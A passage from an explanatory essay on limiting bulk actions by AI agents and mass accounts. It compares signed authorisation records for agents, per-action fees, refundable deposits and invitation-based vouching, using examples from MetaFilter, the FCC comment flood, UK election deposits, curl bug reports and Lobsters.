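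Luitel would apply such limits to the whole task, not only the payment. For the shopper who wanted an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, the signed record would allow 15 minutes of searching and forbid the agent to buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The shopper would approve this version of the record before the agent began.

AP2 is a published specification that companies can adopt, while Luitel's fuller scheme is a proposal. Official standards may take a while to cover this case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is considering how agents should prove their identity and authority, but its first project would cover agents that work inside an organisation and exclude those from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's agent dealing with a shop.

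### Charging for what used to be free

A recipient can also require the sender to give up some money or standing for each act, without limiting the pace. The owner's money or standing then limits acts that neither limited before.

The simplest way to limit agents with money is to charge a fee. MetaFilter, a discussion site, has long charged new members $5 to open an account. Someone who wanted a thousand accounts would have to pay $5,000, and a member whose account is closed by moderators has to pay again to return under another name. But an owner with one account pays only once, however many agents post through it, so a fee restrains agents sharing an account only if it is charged for each action.

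If the FCC had charged $1 per comment, the student who sent 7.7 million comments would have needed $7.7 million. The broadband industry might still have paid for its 8.5 million comments, though they would have cost about $12.7 million instead of $4.2 million. Each of the roughly four million people who wrote genuine comments would also have had to pay $1. A fee falls hardest on people who have little money or no bank card, and it gives well-funded campaigns an advantage over them.

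A refundable deposit is easier on honest people if they expect to get it back. Candidates for the British House of Commons pay a deposit of £500, which they lose unless they win more than 5% of the vote in their constituency. One person standing as a joke needs only £500, but a group that wanted a candidate in all 650 constituencies would need £325,000. The rule also discourages small parties and poorer candidates who have something serious to say but little chance of passing 5%.

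A deposit can also act as a pace limit when agents work in bulk, and that limit tightens automatically when reviewers fall behind. If curl held a $50 deposit on each bug report until its maintainers had judged it, an owner with $10,000 could have only 200 reports waiting at a time. The owner could send 200 reports a week if each took a week to judge, but only 200 a month if each took a month.

It is hard to decide who should get their deposit back. Only about one in six of the reports curl received in 2026 described a real vulnerability, even after the quality of reports improved. If curl returned deposits only for those, a typical reporter would lose $250 in deposits for every real flaw they reported, and curl no longer pays a reward that would make up for it. If curl also returned deposits for honest mistakes, the maintainers would have to judge whether each mistake was honest, which would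 take up time the deposit was meant to save.

Vouching uses standing instead of money. On Lobsters, a discussion site about computing, people can join only if an existing member invites them, and the site publishes who invited whom. If a group of new accounts turns out to be fake, the moderators can see which member let them in. Members therefore have some reason to be careful about whom they invite, and a spammer needs another invitation to open another account.

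Vouching shuts out people who don't know anyone inside. A student who found a serious flaw in curl might have no contacts among its maintainers, while a careless insider could bring in several friends. Vouching also doesn't limit how much members do after they join, so a member who handed an account to a thousand agents could flood the site until a moderator closed the account.
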